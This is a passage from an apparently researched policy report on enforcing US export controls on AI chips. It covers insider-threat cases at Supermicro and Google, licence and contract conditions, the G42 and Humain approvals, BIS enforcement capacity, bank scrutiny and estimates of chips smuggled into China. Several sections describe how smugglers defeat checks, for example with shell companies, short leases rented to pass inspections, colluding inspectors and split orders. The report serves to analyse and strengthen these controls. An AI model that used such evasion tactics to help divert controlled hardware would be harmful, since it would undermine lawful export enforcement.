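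In CISA's terms, Supermicro's programme detected a problem but failed to assess and manage it. The compliance team already had enough evidence to stop the shipments, so more monitoring software would have made little difference. The team needed auditors whom the sales side could not choose, and the authority to keep shipments on hold.

The risk extends to other companies in the supply chain. Focus Taiwan reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted several people over alleged illegal sales of Supermicro servers to China, including a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two Supermicro sales managers, the head of a distributor and a project manager at a data-centre company. If employees at several companies cooperate, each company may receive false confirmation from the next, so a compliance officer should also check with someone outside the sales relationship.

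### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, stole information about AI computing systems without taking any chips. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the 2025 indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

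During this period Ding became involved with a Chinese start-up, which offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China to develop systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company, and that an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look as though he was at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes this evidence.

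Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after the first upload. According to the original indictment of March 2024, Ding copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Google suspended his access only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of his own company. It then searched his network history, found the earlier uploads and discovered from camera footage that someone else had been using his badge.

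A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

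Several workplace controls might have caught the theft earlier. The indictment described Ding's job as developing software for GPUs, so stricter access limits might have kept some of the files about Google's own chips from him. Google could also have blocked large uploads to personal accounts and compared door records with log-ins to flag any employee who seemed to enter a California office while connecting from China. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. It still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, so a more skilled thief could probably avoid detection more easily at a small cloud operator.

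### How well programmes detect insiders

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the share of insiders that these programmes catch, which would require knowing how many went undetected. According to Arries, CISA cites research that companies took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. That average excludes incidents that companies never found and covers all kinds of insider incident, not just those involving chips or AI secrets.

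Studies of known cases suggest that colleagues often notice warning signs. Keeney and colleagues found that 80 percent of the saboteurs they studied had behaved unusually at work beforehand. But the study had no comparison group of innocent employees. Many people argue angrily with a manager or start working odd hours, and very few go on to sabotage anything. Investigators who know someone is guilty are also likely to remember the same behaviour as more suspicious.

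Researchers have tested detection software mostly on simulated data, because companies rarely share records of real insiders. Aaron Tuor and colleagues (2017) used artificial computer logs that included made-up insiders in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*. On average, their best model rated insider activity more suspicious than about 95.5 percent of all activity. If the software gave each of 2,000 employees one score a day, about 90 would still score higher than a typical insider. A small team could not investigate 90 people every day, so it would have to combine the scores with other evidence.

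Ted Senator and colleagues (2013) came closer to real conditions in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. They used monitoring records from about 5,500 employees, but a separate team added simulated misconduct to the data. A real insider may know what the software flags and avoid it. For now, the case for preventive controls is stronger than the case for detection software, since requiring a second signature works without predicting who is dishonest. But the support for preventive controls comes mainly from reasoning and individual cases, because controlled trials in data centres also seem to be lacking.

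### Executives who can overrule the programme

A programme designed for technicians may do nothing about the people who can do the most damage. In the fraud examiners' 2024 report, owners and executives committed 19 percent of the frauds, with a median theft of $500,000, compared with $60,000 for ordinary employees. An executive has the authority to approve an exception, replace an auditor or cut the compliance budget. Liaw was also a close confidant of Supermicro's chief executive, according to Fortune (2026), so a compliance officer might reasonably have worried about accusing him.

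The usual safeguard is to give the compliance officer direct access to independent directors, and to let only those directors dismiss her or set her pay. An executive who wants to lift a hold on a shipment has to ask them in writing and can't vote on the request. Bad decisions are still possible, but they leave a record and require more people to cooperate. If executives object that a cautious officer could block good business for months, the company can give the directors a deadline of, say, ten days to decide, and keep the servers in the warehouse until then.

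These arrangements are weaker at a small private company where the founder owns all the shares and appoints every director, because he can change any internal control meant to bind him. Employees there need a way to report to someone he doesn't control, such as a supplier or BIS. The same is true at a large company if the directors are too close to the chief executive, which is one reason Nvidia's investigation of its own executives uses outside lawyers.

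### The harm that surveillance does to staff

Monitoring affects all employees, including the great majority who will never steal anything. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022), combined results from 94 samples of workers. Monitored workers reported slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, and the analysis found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. The studies covered performance monitoring, so security monitoring may have different effects.

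Surveillance might encourage misconduct. Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in *Stripped of Agency* (2022) that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own behaviour. If that applies to data centres, an operator that records every keystroke could cause some of the resentment it is trying to detect. It would also collect much private information about health, family and union activity.

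The American Public Power Association reports that CISA says an insider threat programme should help people and not be a "gotcha" programme. For example, an operator could offer a loan or counselling to an employee in debt before a smuggler offers them money. But employees will be reluctant to mention debts if they expect to lose their access as soon as they do.

Operators should monitor chips and accounts more closely than people. An operator needs to know who removed a server, approved a customer or copied a large file, but it rarely needs to read private messages or film staff in the canteen. It should tell employees what it records, delete the records after a fixed period and require a second person's approval before anyone searches one employee's history. Some countries already require part of this by law. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that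 Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his private messages, because they had not properly considered whether he had received advance notice or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

The members of the insider-threat team need monitoring too. They can see which employees are in debt, which doors have no cameras and which alarms the company ignores, so any member of the team would be a valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service.

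## Enforcing the conditions through licences, contracts and host governments

An operator can drop its two-person rule or overrule its compliance officer unless it has promised someone that it won't. To enforce that promise, the other party needs a deadline for the operator to show it has complied, a way to check, and something to withhold if it hasn't. BIS can get these through a licence, while suppliers and landlords get them through contracts. If a sale needs no licence, the contract may be the only document that mentions staff vetting or stock counts.

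### Passing a duty down the chain

Breaching a licence condition violates the EAR. The exporter holding the licence must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and BIS can require the exporter to obtain their written acknowledgement. An operator in Johor might therefore learn from its supplier that it has to vet its technicians. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licensing information, including these conditions, confidential.

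A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. If a distributor sells 200 servers to an operator, which rents them to a reseller, the distributor usually can't enforce anything against the reseller. Each contract therefore has to repeat the duties in the one above it, which lawyers call flowing them down. The operator would require the reseller to name its large clients and their ultimate parents, and to accept the same inspections the operator accepts from the distributor. A landlord needs similar terms for its tenants, and should make them put the same terms in any sublease.

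Many audit clauses allow one visit a year on 30 days' notice, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. A better clause lets the supplier choose the auditor and visit on a day or two's notice, and covers billing, door-entry and vetting records as well as the machines. It should also let the supplier pass the results to BIS. Holland & Knight explain that, under the remote-access rule, a supplier must "obtain and be able to provide" information about the data centre's customer checks. A confidentiality clause that let the supplier read the information but not share it could put the supplier in breach of the rule.

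A supplier that ships a server to an American company in one of the five added countries on the 31st may have to file its monthly report to BIS the next day. The contract should therefore require the buyer to name its parent company and any additional users before shipment.

The law firm Morgan Lewis advises data centres that lease equipment to customers to agree in advance who will give exporters the information and commitments they need for a licence. It also warns that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, for example, lets Chinese companies sue those that carry out foreign measures that count as discriminatory under the law. The firm suggests that each side instead promise to provide accurate information that the other needs to comply with its own laws. This avoids endorsing US law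 but leaves more room for argument about what the customer has agreed to.

The supplier also needs a contractual right to stop supplying a customer on suspicion. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, it may have to stop long before it could prove anything in court. If the contract allows it to stop only after a proven breach, it would then have to break either the contract or the law. Once it has sold servers, the supplier can withhold only further shipments, spare parts and technical support. Leasing the servers would give it a stronger claim to recover them, but it would probably have to go to a local court, and the servers might be gone by then.

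### What to require as proof

A regulator should be able to test each promise against records that the operator did not create for the inspection, or with help from someone the operator does not control. The table gives a short model with suggested intervals, which might reasonably be longer for a small site.

| Promise | Weak proof | Proof to require | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips are at the named site | A list signed by the operator | The supplier's list, checked by random inspection or electronic identity | Within 30 days of delivery, then every quarter at unannounced times |
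| No restricted company exceeds its limit | A certificate from the operator | Billing data showing TPP by ultimate parent, with ownership evidence | Monthly |
| Resellers check their clients | A copy of the reseller's policy | Complete files on clients that the auditor picks from billing records | Twice a year |
| Everyone with access has been vetted | A description of the vetting process | Badge and log-in lists matched to dated vetting decisions | Yearly, and when someone changes jobs |
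| The operator reports problems | A promise to report | A log of all suspicions, including those it dismissed | Within three days for serious cases |
| The operator can cut off a customer | A termination clause | A supervised test of suspending an account | Before the first shipment |

The third and fourth rows depend on matching two lists. An auditor who sees only vetting files can confirm that they are in order, but won't notice a contractor who has a badge and no file. The log of dismissed suspicions also helps auditors find gaps, because if a site with 2,000 employees records no suspicions in a year, its staff probably aren't looking for them.

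These records contain trade secrets and personal information, so the regulator should ask only for what it needs. For example, it needs evidence that someone assessed the technicians and reached a decision, but not their medical or financial details.

### Microsoft and G42

In 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Around that time, G42 promised US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

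The companies also made a binding security agreement in consultation with both governments. They do not appear to have published the full text. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This lets Microsoft avoid the UAE's courts, but the US government depends on a private company to act. Microsoft can see far more of G42's business than a visiting inspector could, but it also owns part of G42, so it may be reluctant to damage the company or admit that it chose a bad partner.

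Axios reported in December 2024 that the United States had licensed chips for a Microsoft-run data centre in the UAE on condition that Microsoft keep out personnel from countries under US arms embargoes, personnel on the Entity List, and people working for organisations headquartered in China. If that report is accurate, the licence required Microsoft to screen people partly by nationality and partly by current employer. This may have been stricter than BIS's repealed standard for trusted data centres, which covered past employers.

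### The 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and the United States agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. It included a 1-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia signed an AI memorandum with the United States in November 2025. That month, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

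The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. NDTV Profit cites people familiar with the agreements who said the terms covered diversion to adversary countries but would not describe either company's conditions. Humain had publicly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei. That promise is fairly easy to check, but it has little to do with who uses Humain's American chips.

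G42 said it would run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance framework approved under US government guidelines. The announcement, as it appears in Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025), calls the framework "world-class". The framework may well be strict, but the announcement doesn't explain how G42 identifies customers, whom it refuses to hire, or who audits it. Publishing the share of customers checked or the number of audits is unlikely to help smugglers much, though it is sensible to keep details of guards and alarms secret.

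### From a licence to a place on a list

In July 2026 BIS allowed G42 and its computing subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the organisations in the UAE that may do so: the two companies, UAE government agencies, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi.

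The entries for G42 and Core42 list only what the companies may receive, with the address column reserved for later. They contain no KYC, audit or staff conditions. The companies may be bound by other, private commitments, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that certain UAE companies have developed security and anti-diversion measures in connection with earlier authorisations. The firm expects those measures to shape what the US government asks of others in the region. A competitor in Oman, for example, would have trouble copying the measures because it has no access to the text.

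A listed company can receive chips without a licence only if every end user is also on the list. The EAR generally defines an end user as whoever receives and ultimately uses the exported item, which would ordinarily mean the data-centre operator and not someone who rents its computing power. If cloud customers counted as end users, G42 could serve hardly anyone with these chips except the other listed organisations. If they don't count, G42's customers are checked under the separate end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR instead of through the list. BIS confirms in the July rule that those controls still apply to listed companies.

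The remote-access rule added one of them in November. Even if each GB300 had only the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, 35,000 GB300s would total about 1.26 billion TPP. G42 would therefore need a licence, despite being on the July list, to provide more than about 1 percent of that capacity to Chinese companies, except for qualifying recommender systems.

Holland & Knight include the UAE in their account of the November rule, but BIS's summary omits it, probably because the licence requirement there was not new. In July BIS had moved the UAE out of the country groups that automatically need a licence, but it kept enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement there. When BIS repealed that requirement in November, it had to name the UAE separately to keep requiring licences there. As of early December 2026, an unlisted Emirati company needs a licence and G42 does not.

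G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS. The rule doesn't define the phrase, but June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says it could mean moving their headquarters, acquiring an American parent or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring. An American parent would make little difference to the risk of diversion if the same managers and staff still ran the same buildings.

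The expiry date is probably the strongest condition in the published rule. BIS normally needs a reason to take something away from a company, but here it can let the permission expire by doing nothing. If G42 applies, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS could use the application to demand evidence like that in the table above. But 30 days is too short for a proper audit of several large data centres, so BIS would have to start the audit before the application arrives.

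Humain still depends on a licence. Park says the United States can revoke it for a specific product or user, and contrasts this with the UAE's "standing status". The Saudi arrangement is better for enforcement because every new licence lets BIS ask questions and change the terms. BIS expects the UAE changes, which also cover goods other than chips, to eliminate about 50 applications a year. That saves work on both sides, but it also gives BIS about 50 fewer chances a year to question companies.

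### What BIS has to enforce with

BIS is a small agency. Congress gave it $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before, to regulate goods ranging from machine tools to missile parts. The whole 2026 budget would buy fewer than 800 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each. BIS has fewer than 600 employees, many of whom process licences or write rules.

The US Commerce Department stations about a dozen export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks and train local officials. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The July rule mentions an officer's presence in the UAE, which Park thinks may make compliance there "more legible to Washington" than in Saudi Arabia.

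BIS carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, across all countries and kinds of goods. An officer who did nothing else and visited three data centres a week for 40 weeks would make 120 visits a year. That might be enough to visit every large AI data centre in Southeast Asia once, but not to trace each one's customers. BIS therefore has to rely on operators' reports and private auditors for routine checks, and save its own visits for suspicious cases and random tests of the auditors.

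In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the American company Applied Materials would pay $252 million, more than BIS's annual budget, for illegally exporting chip-making equipment. The money goes to the Treasury. BIS can fine a company about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators also face up to 20 years in prison and criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods altogether, which may frighten a growing cloud operator more than a fine.

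How well a fine deters depends on how BIS sets it. Suppose a distributor sells 200 servers for $60 million and makes a $6 million profit. The maximum fine, twice the transaction value, would be $120 million, and the expected fine would exceed the profit if the chance of paying it were above 5 percent. But BIS often settles for less than the maximum. When the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei worth about $1.1 billion, BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on those sales. If the distributor expected a fine of only twice its profit, or $12 million, the chance of paying it would have to be above 50 percent for the expected fine to exceed the profit.

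Neither fine would deter a shell company with no assets. The threats that matter to its owners are prison and seizure of the servers, and the United States usually needs another government's help to carry out either.

### Why the host government has to agree

Under international law, a state may not exercise its official powers in another state's territory without that state's permission, so a US inspector in Malaysia has no right to enter or search a building, seize records or compel anyone to answer questions. An operator can agree in a contract to admit BIS, but the host government can still forbid the visit. Singaporean police took part when BIS officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025.

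BIS can put pressure on reluctant governments through their companies. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) describes a policy that lets BIS add a company to the Entity List if the host government persistently fails to cooperate with end-use checks. BIS allowed 60 days before putting the company on a warning list, and another 60 before it could move it to the Entity List. China soon became more cooperative, and in December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the warning list after completing checks.

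That policy punishes a company for its government's decision, which is harsh on an honest operator. But it gives the operator a reason to lobby for the visit, and without the policy BIS would have to rely on trust for chips it was not allowed to see. The November rule's threats against governments that tolerate evasion extend the pressure to whole countries.

#### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This gives Malaysian customs officers a local law to enforce, so they don't have to decide whether a shipment breaks American law. The permit requirement does not affect a Chinese company that rents the chips while they stay in Johor.

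Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Comparing the two figures could help officials spot missing servers. A site that has imported 1,000 eight-chip servers should need 10 megawatts or more at full load. If it draws only 4, an official has reason to ask where the rest of the servers are, though they might be idle or waiting for installation. Power use won't identify the customers, so the measure does much more against diversion than against remote access.

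#### Singapore

Singapore requires permits for goods on its own strategic list, which largely follows international agreements rather than the American chip controls. This helps explain why the charges in the Singapore server case were for fraud. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce US export controls but does not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around them. He said it would help with US checks and act firmly against companies that break local law. Singapore does not appear to have matched Malaysia's planned disclosure duty.

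Wong's position is more consistent than it may sound, because a trading port can hardly promise to enforce every foreign government's rules, particularly when two of its largest partners disagree about them. But his position leaves a gap in enforcement if a company tells its supplier the truth, breaks only American law and declines to cooperate.

### Banks that ask about chips

Banks can ask data-centre operators questions that inspectors can't, because the operators need their money. NDTV Profit reports that after the November rule, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks began asking data-centre clients in Southeast Asia who uses their chips and how they comply. The banks are especially interested in neoclouds, and have also questioned private equity firms that finance data centres. Standard Chartered and banks operating in Singapore are keeping the city's financial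 regulator informed.

The banks have their own legal reasons to ask, because General Prohibition 10 covers financing, and they also want their loans repaid. If BIS cuts off an operator's supply or its Chinese tenants leave, the operator may be unable to repay. Lenders have already stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that China's ByteDance was to use. An operator that might take weeks to answer a supplier will probably answer faster if the bank is holding back the next instalment.

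Existing loans are harder to use for this purpose. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, says its standard terms require borrowers to warrant that they comply with domestic and international laws. A borrower in Johor could argue that an American regulation is neither domestic nor international law. US banks have added language to pending deals, which should reduce such disputes. But if a bank declares an old loan in breach, it may have to recognise a loss. The research firm Natixis says banks in Singapore and Malaysia are among the biggest lenders to China-linked data centres and would suffer if Chinese tenants left.

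The reviews are likely to work best before a bank lends. Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation (OCBC), one of the three Singaporean banks, says it doesn't expect serious problems because most of its data-centre lending is to large American cloud companies. Riskier operators may borrow from lenders that ask fewer questions, or from the Chinese customer itself. A loan from the customer would at least show up in the ownership checks.

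### Who gains from not asking

The seller benefits soonest from a sale, because its staff earn commission when the servers ship. Asking about the buyer's customers can only delay or lose the sale. The knowledge standard is meant to make it risky to stay ignorant, but any penalty may come years later, after the salesperson has left. A seller that hopes to do business with American suppliers for decades has more to lose than a new distributor.

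An operator's incentive to comply with the conditions depends largely on whether it needs more chips. A company that plans to double in size needs continued supply, so it will probably check who its customers are. One that has filled its data centre and signed a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant has much less to fear from a ban on future exports. Regulators should therefore get the important promises before delivery, and require large orders to be delivered in instalments so that the operator still has shipments to lose if it breaks those promises.

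Auditors have an incentive not to ask too much if the operator chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Counting servers is easier than measuring emissions, and tracing a customer's owners is harder, but BIS could use the same arrangement by requiring operators to pay into a fund.

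A host government that asks little of companies gains investment, electricity sales and good relations with China, but it risks losing access to American chips if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notices. The United States also has mixed interests. The UAE has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), and several of the largest American technology companies are building there. EnterpriseAM reports that an Abu Dhabi company also bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and that Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced chip approvals, though nobody has shown that it did. Publishing the security conditions for G42 and Humain, with sensitive details removed, would let outsiders judge whether the two companies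 had to promise as much as others.

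## How much diversion the checks can prevent

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, before the remote-access rule required suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. Researchers have no direct count, so they infer the number from court cases, news reports, advertisements and customs records, each of which misses part of the trade.

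### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. They based this estimate on factors such as the number of sellers in China and how many chips each sold in a year, using rough values from news reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual GPU cards. The listings that stated stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the other listings were similar, the total would be near 100,000 (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). That total may be too high, because some listings may be fake and two sellers may advertise the same stock, but it may also miss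 large sales, since someone who wants thousands of chips is unlikely to buy them through a public advertisement.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a B200 counts as slightly more than two.

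Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales per seller and added chips that bypass those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

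The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists discover. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allows for 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had found 150,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and about 190,000 at 80 percent. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversion. The second estimate uses much of the method and data from Grunewald and Fist, so the two studies' rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

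Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would represent about 85,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

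The highest recent estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis did not publish a number of chips. Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the rated power of the chip alone. If SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole servers, at roughly 10 kilowatts for eight H100s, the total would be about 1.2 million chips. Outsiders can't check the estimate without knowing whether it counts chips alone or whole servers.

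Public documents reveal only a tiny part of this diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents.

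In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said that diversion came to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases" and was "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But court cases include only the smugglers who were caught, and even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of chips. The company says that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service, and half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

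Jensen Huang conceded more on 3 December, when he told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China "from our customers' customers' customer". But he said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its products (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

### Rented and licensed chips

Smuggling is only one source of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Most of this comes from chips made by Chinese manufacturers and chips rented abroad. Checks that stopped all smuggling would therefore still leave Chinese developers with most of the computing power they have now.

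Licensed sales could also exceed smuggling. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are at least as powerful as an H100 by the EAR's measure. If the sellers had shipped all of them, China would have gained more computing power from six months of approvals than Epoch AI thinks it gained from two years of smuggling.

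Few of the chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. But the sales policy remains in place, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the policy could permit exports of up to one million chips.

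### A model of three checks

A simple model shows why a series of checks can work very well or quite badly. Suppose a smuggler orders servers through a shell company. The seller checks who owns the company and whether it has a data centre, then sends an inspector after delivery. Assume each check stops 60 percent of attempts. The model's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well the real checks work.

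If three checks each miss 40 percent of diversion attempts, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But all three checks might rest on the same false document, such as a forged lease. The seller accepts the lease as proof that the company is a real business and has a data centre, and the inspector goes to the address on it. A lease that fools the seller will probably fool the inspector too, so up to 40 percent of attempts succeed. A fourth check that relied on the same lease would not lower that figure.

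Grunewald and Fist describe a similar case, reported by The Information, involving an order for about 2,400 H100s. A broker in Malaysia helped a company in eastern China set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. He also rented space in a data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, then shipped them to China. The Epoch AI report adds that the $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The rented space gave the company an address, evidence of capacity and a site to inspect, so three apparently separate checks depended on one short lease. A second inspection six months later would have been much harder to pass.

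Checks can also fail together because the same people carry them out. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an incentive to sell, often inspect the servers, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Even a few well-connected smugglers can substantially raise the average success rate of diversion attempts. The table compares two ways of adding a fourth check, assuming that one attempt in ten has help from an insider who can defeat all of the first three.

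| Checks | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, no inside help | 6.4% |
| Three checks, with inside help in one attempt in ten | 15.8% |
| The same, plus a fourth check that the insider can also defeat | 12.3% |
| The same, plus a fourth check by someone the insider can't influence | 6.3% |
| Three checks that all rely on one false document | Up to 40% |

Both versions of the fourth check stop 60 percent of ordinary attempts. The version carried out by an outsider prevents more diversion because it also stops 60 percent of attempts with inside help, which make up most of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

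#### Repeated attempts and smaller orders

A smuggler who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 6.4 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 48 percent (1 − 0.936¹⁰). At 40 percent per attempt, it is more than 99 percent. The checks therefore work much better if the smuggler loses something valuable when an attempt fails. After a refused order, the smuggler only has to send a few more emails and perhaps set up a new shell company. If customs officers seize servers that the smuggler has already paid for, the loss may be tens of millions of dollars.

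A smuggler who splits an order is more likely to get some chips but much less likely to get them all. Suppose a smuggler wants 10,000 chips. A single order has a 6.4 percent chance of delivering all of them and otherwise delivers none. If the smuggler instead places ten independent orders of 1,000, each with the same 6.4 percent chance, the chance of getting at least 1,000 chips is 48 percent, and the chance of getting all 10,000 is almost zero. The smuggler gets 640 chips on average either way.

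That changes if small orders get less attention. If each check stops only 20 percent of them, about half get through all three (0.8³), and the smuggler gets an average of 5,120 chips. A seller that saves its best checks for large orders should therefore add up the orders that share an owner, address or source of money and treat the total as one order.

#### What black-market prices suggest

Resale prices in China give a rough upper limit on the share of hardware smugglers have been losing. A smuggler who loses a third of the servers they buy has to sell the rest at 1.5 times what they paid to break even, and one who loses half has to charge double. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. If smugglers were making money at those prices, they were probably losing no more than a third to a half of what they bought, and less once bribes and freight are included.

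The figures for 2024 suggest the checks were less effective. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips that year cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and usually arrived within weeks. Sellers may still have refused many suspicious orders, which would hardly have affected the price, but smugglers evidently found other sellers without much trouble.

The Taiwanese case over Supermicro servers supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with B300 chips illegally, 74 of which reached China, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 57 percent, far above the 6.4 percent in the model. A single case can't establish a success rate, particularly since investigators may never hear of a scheme in which every server arrives.

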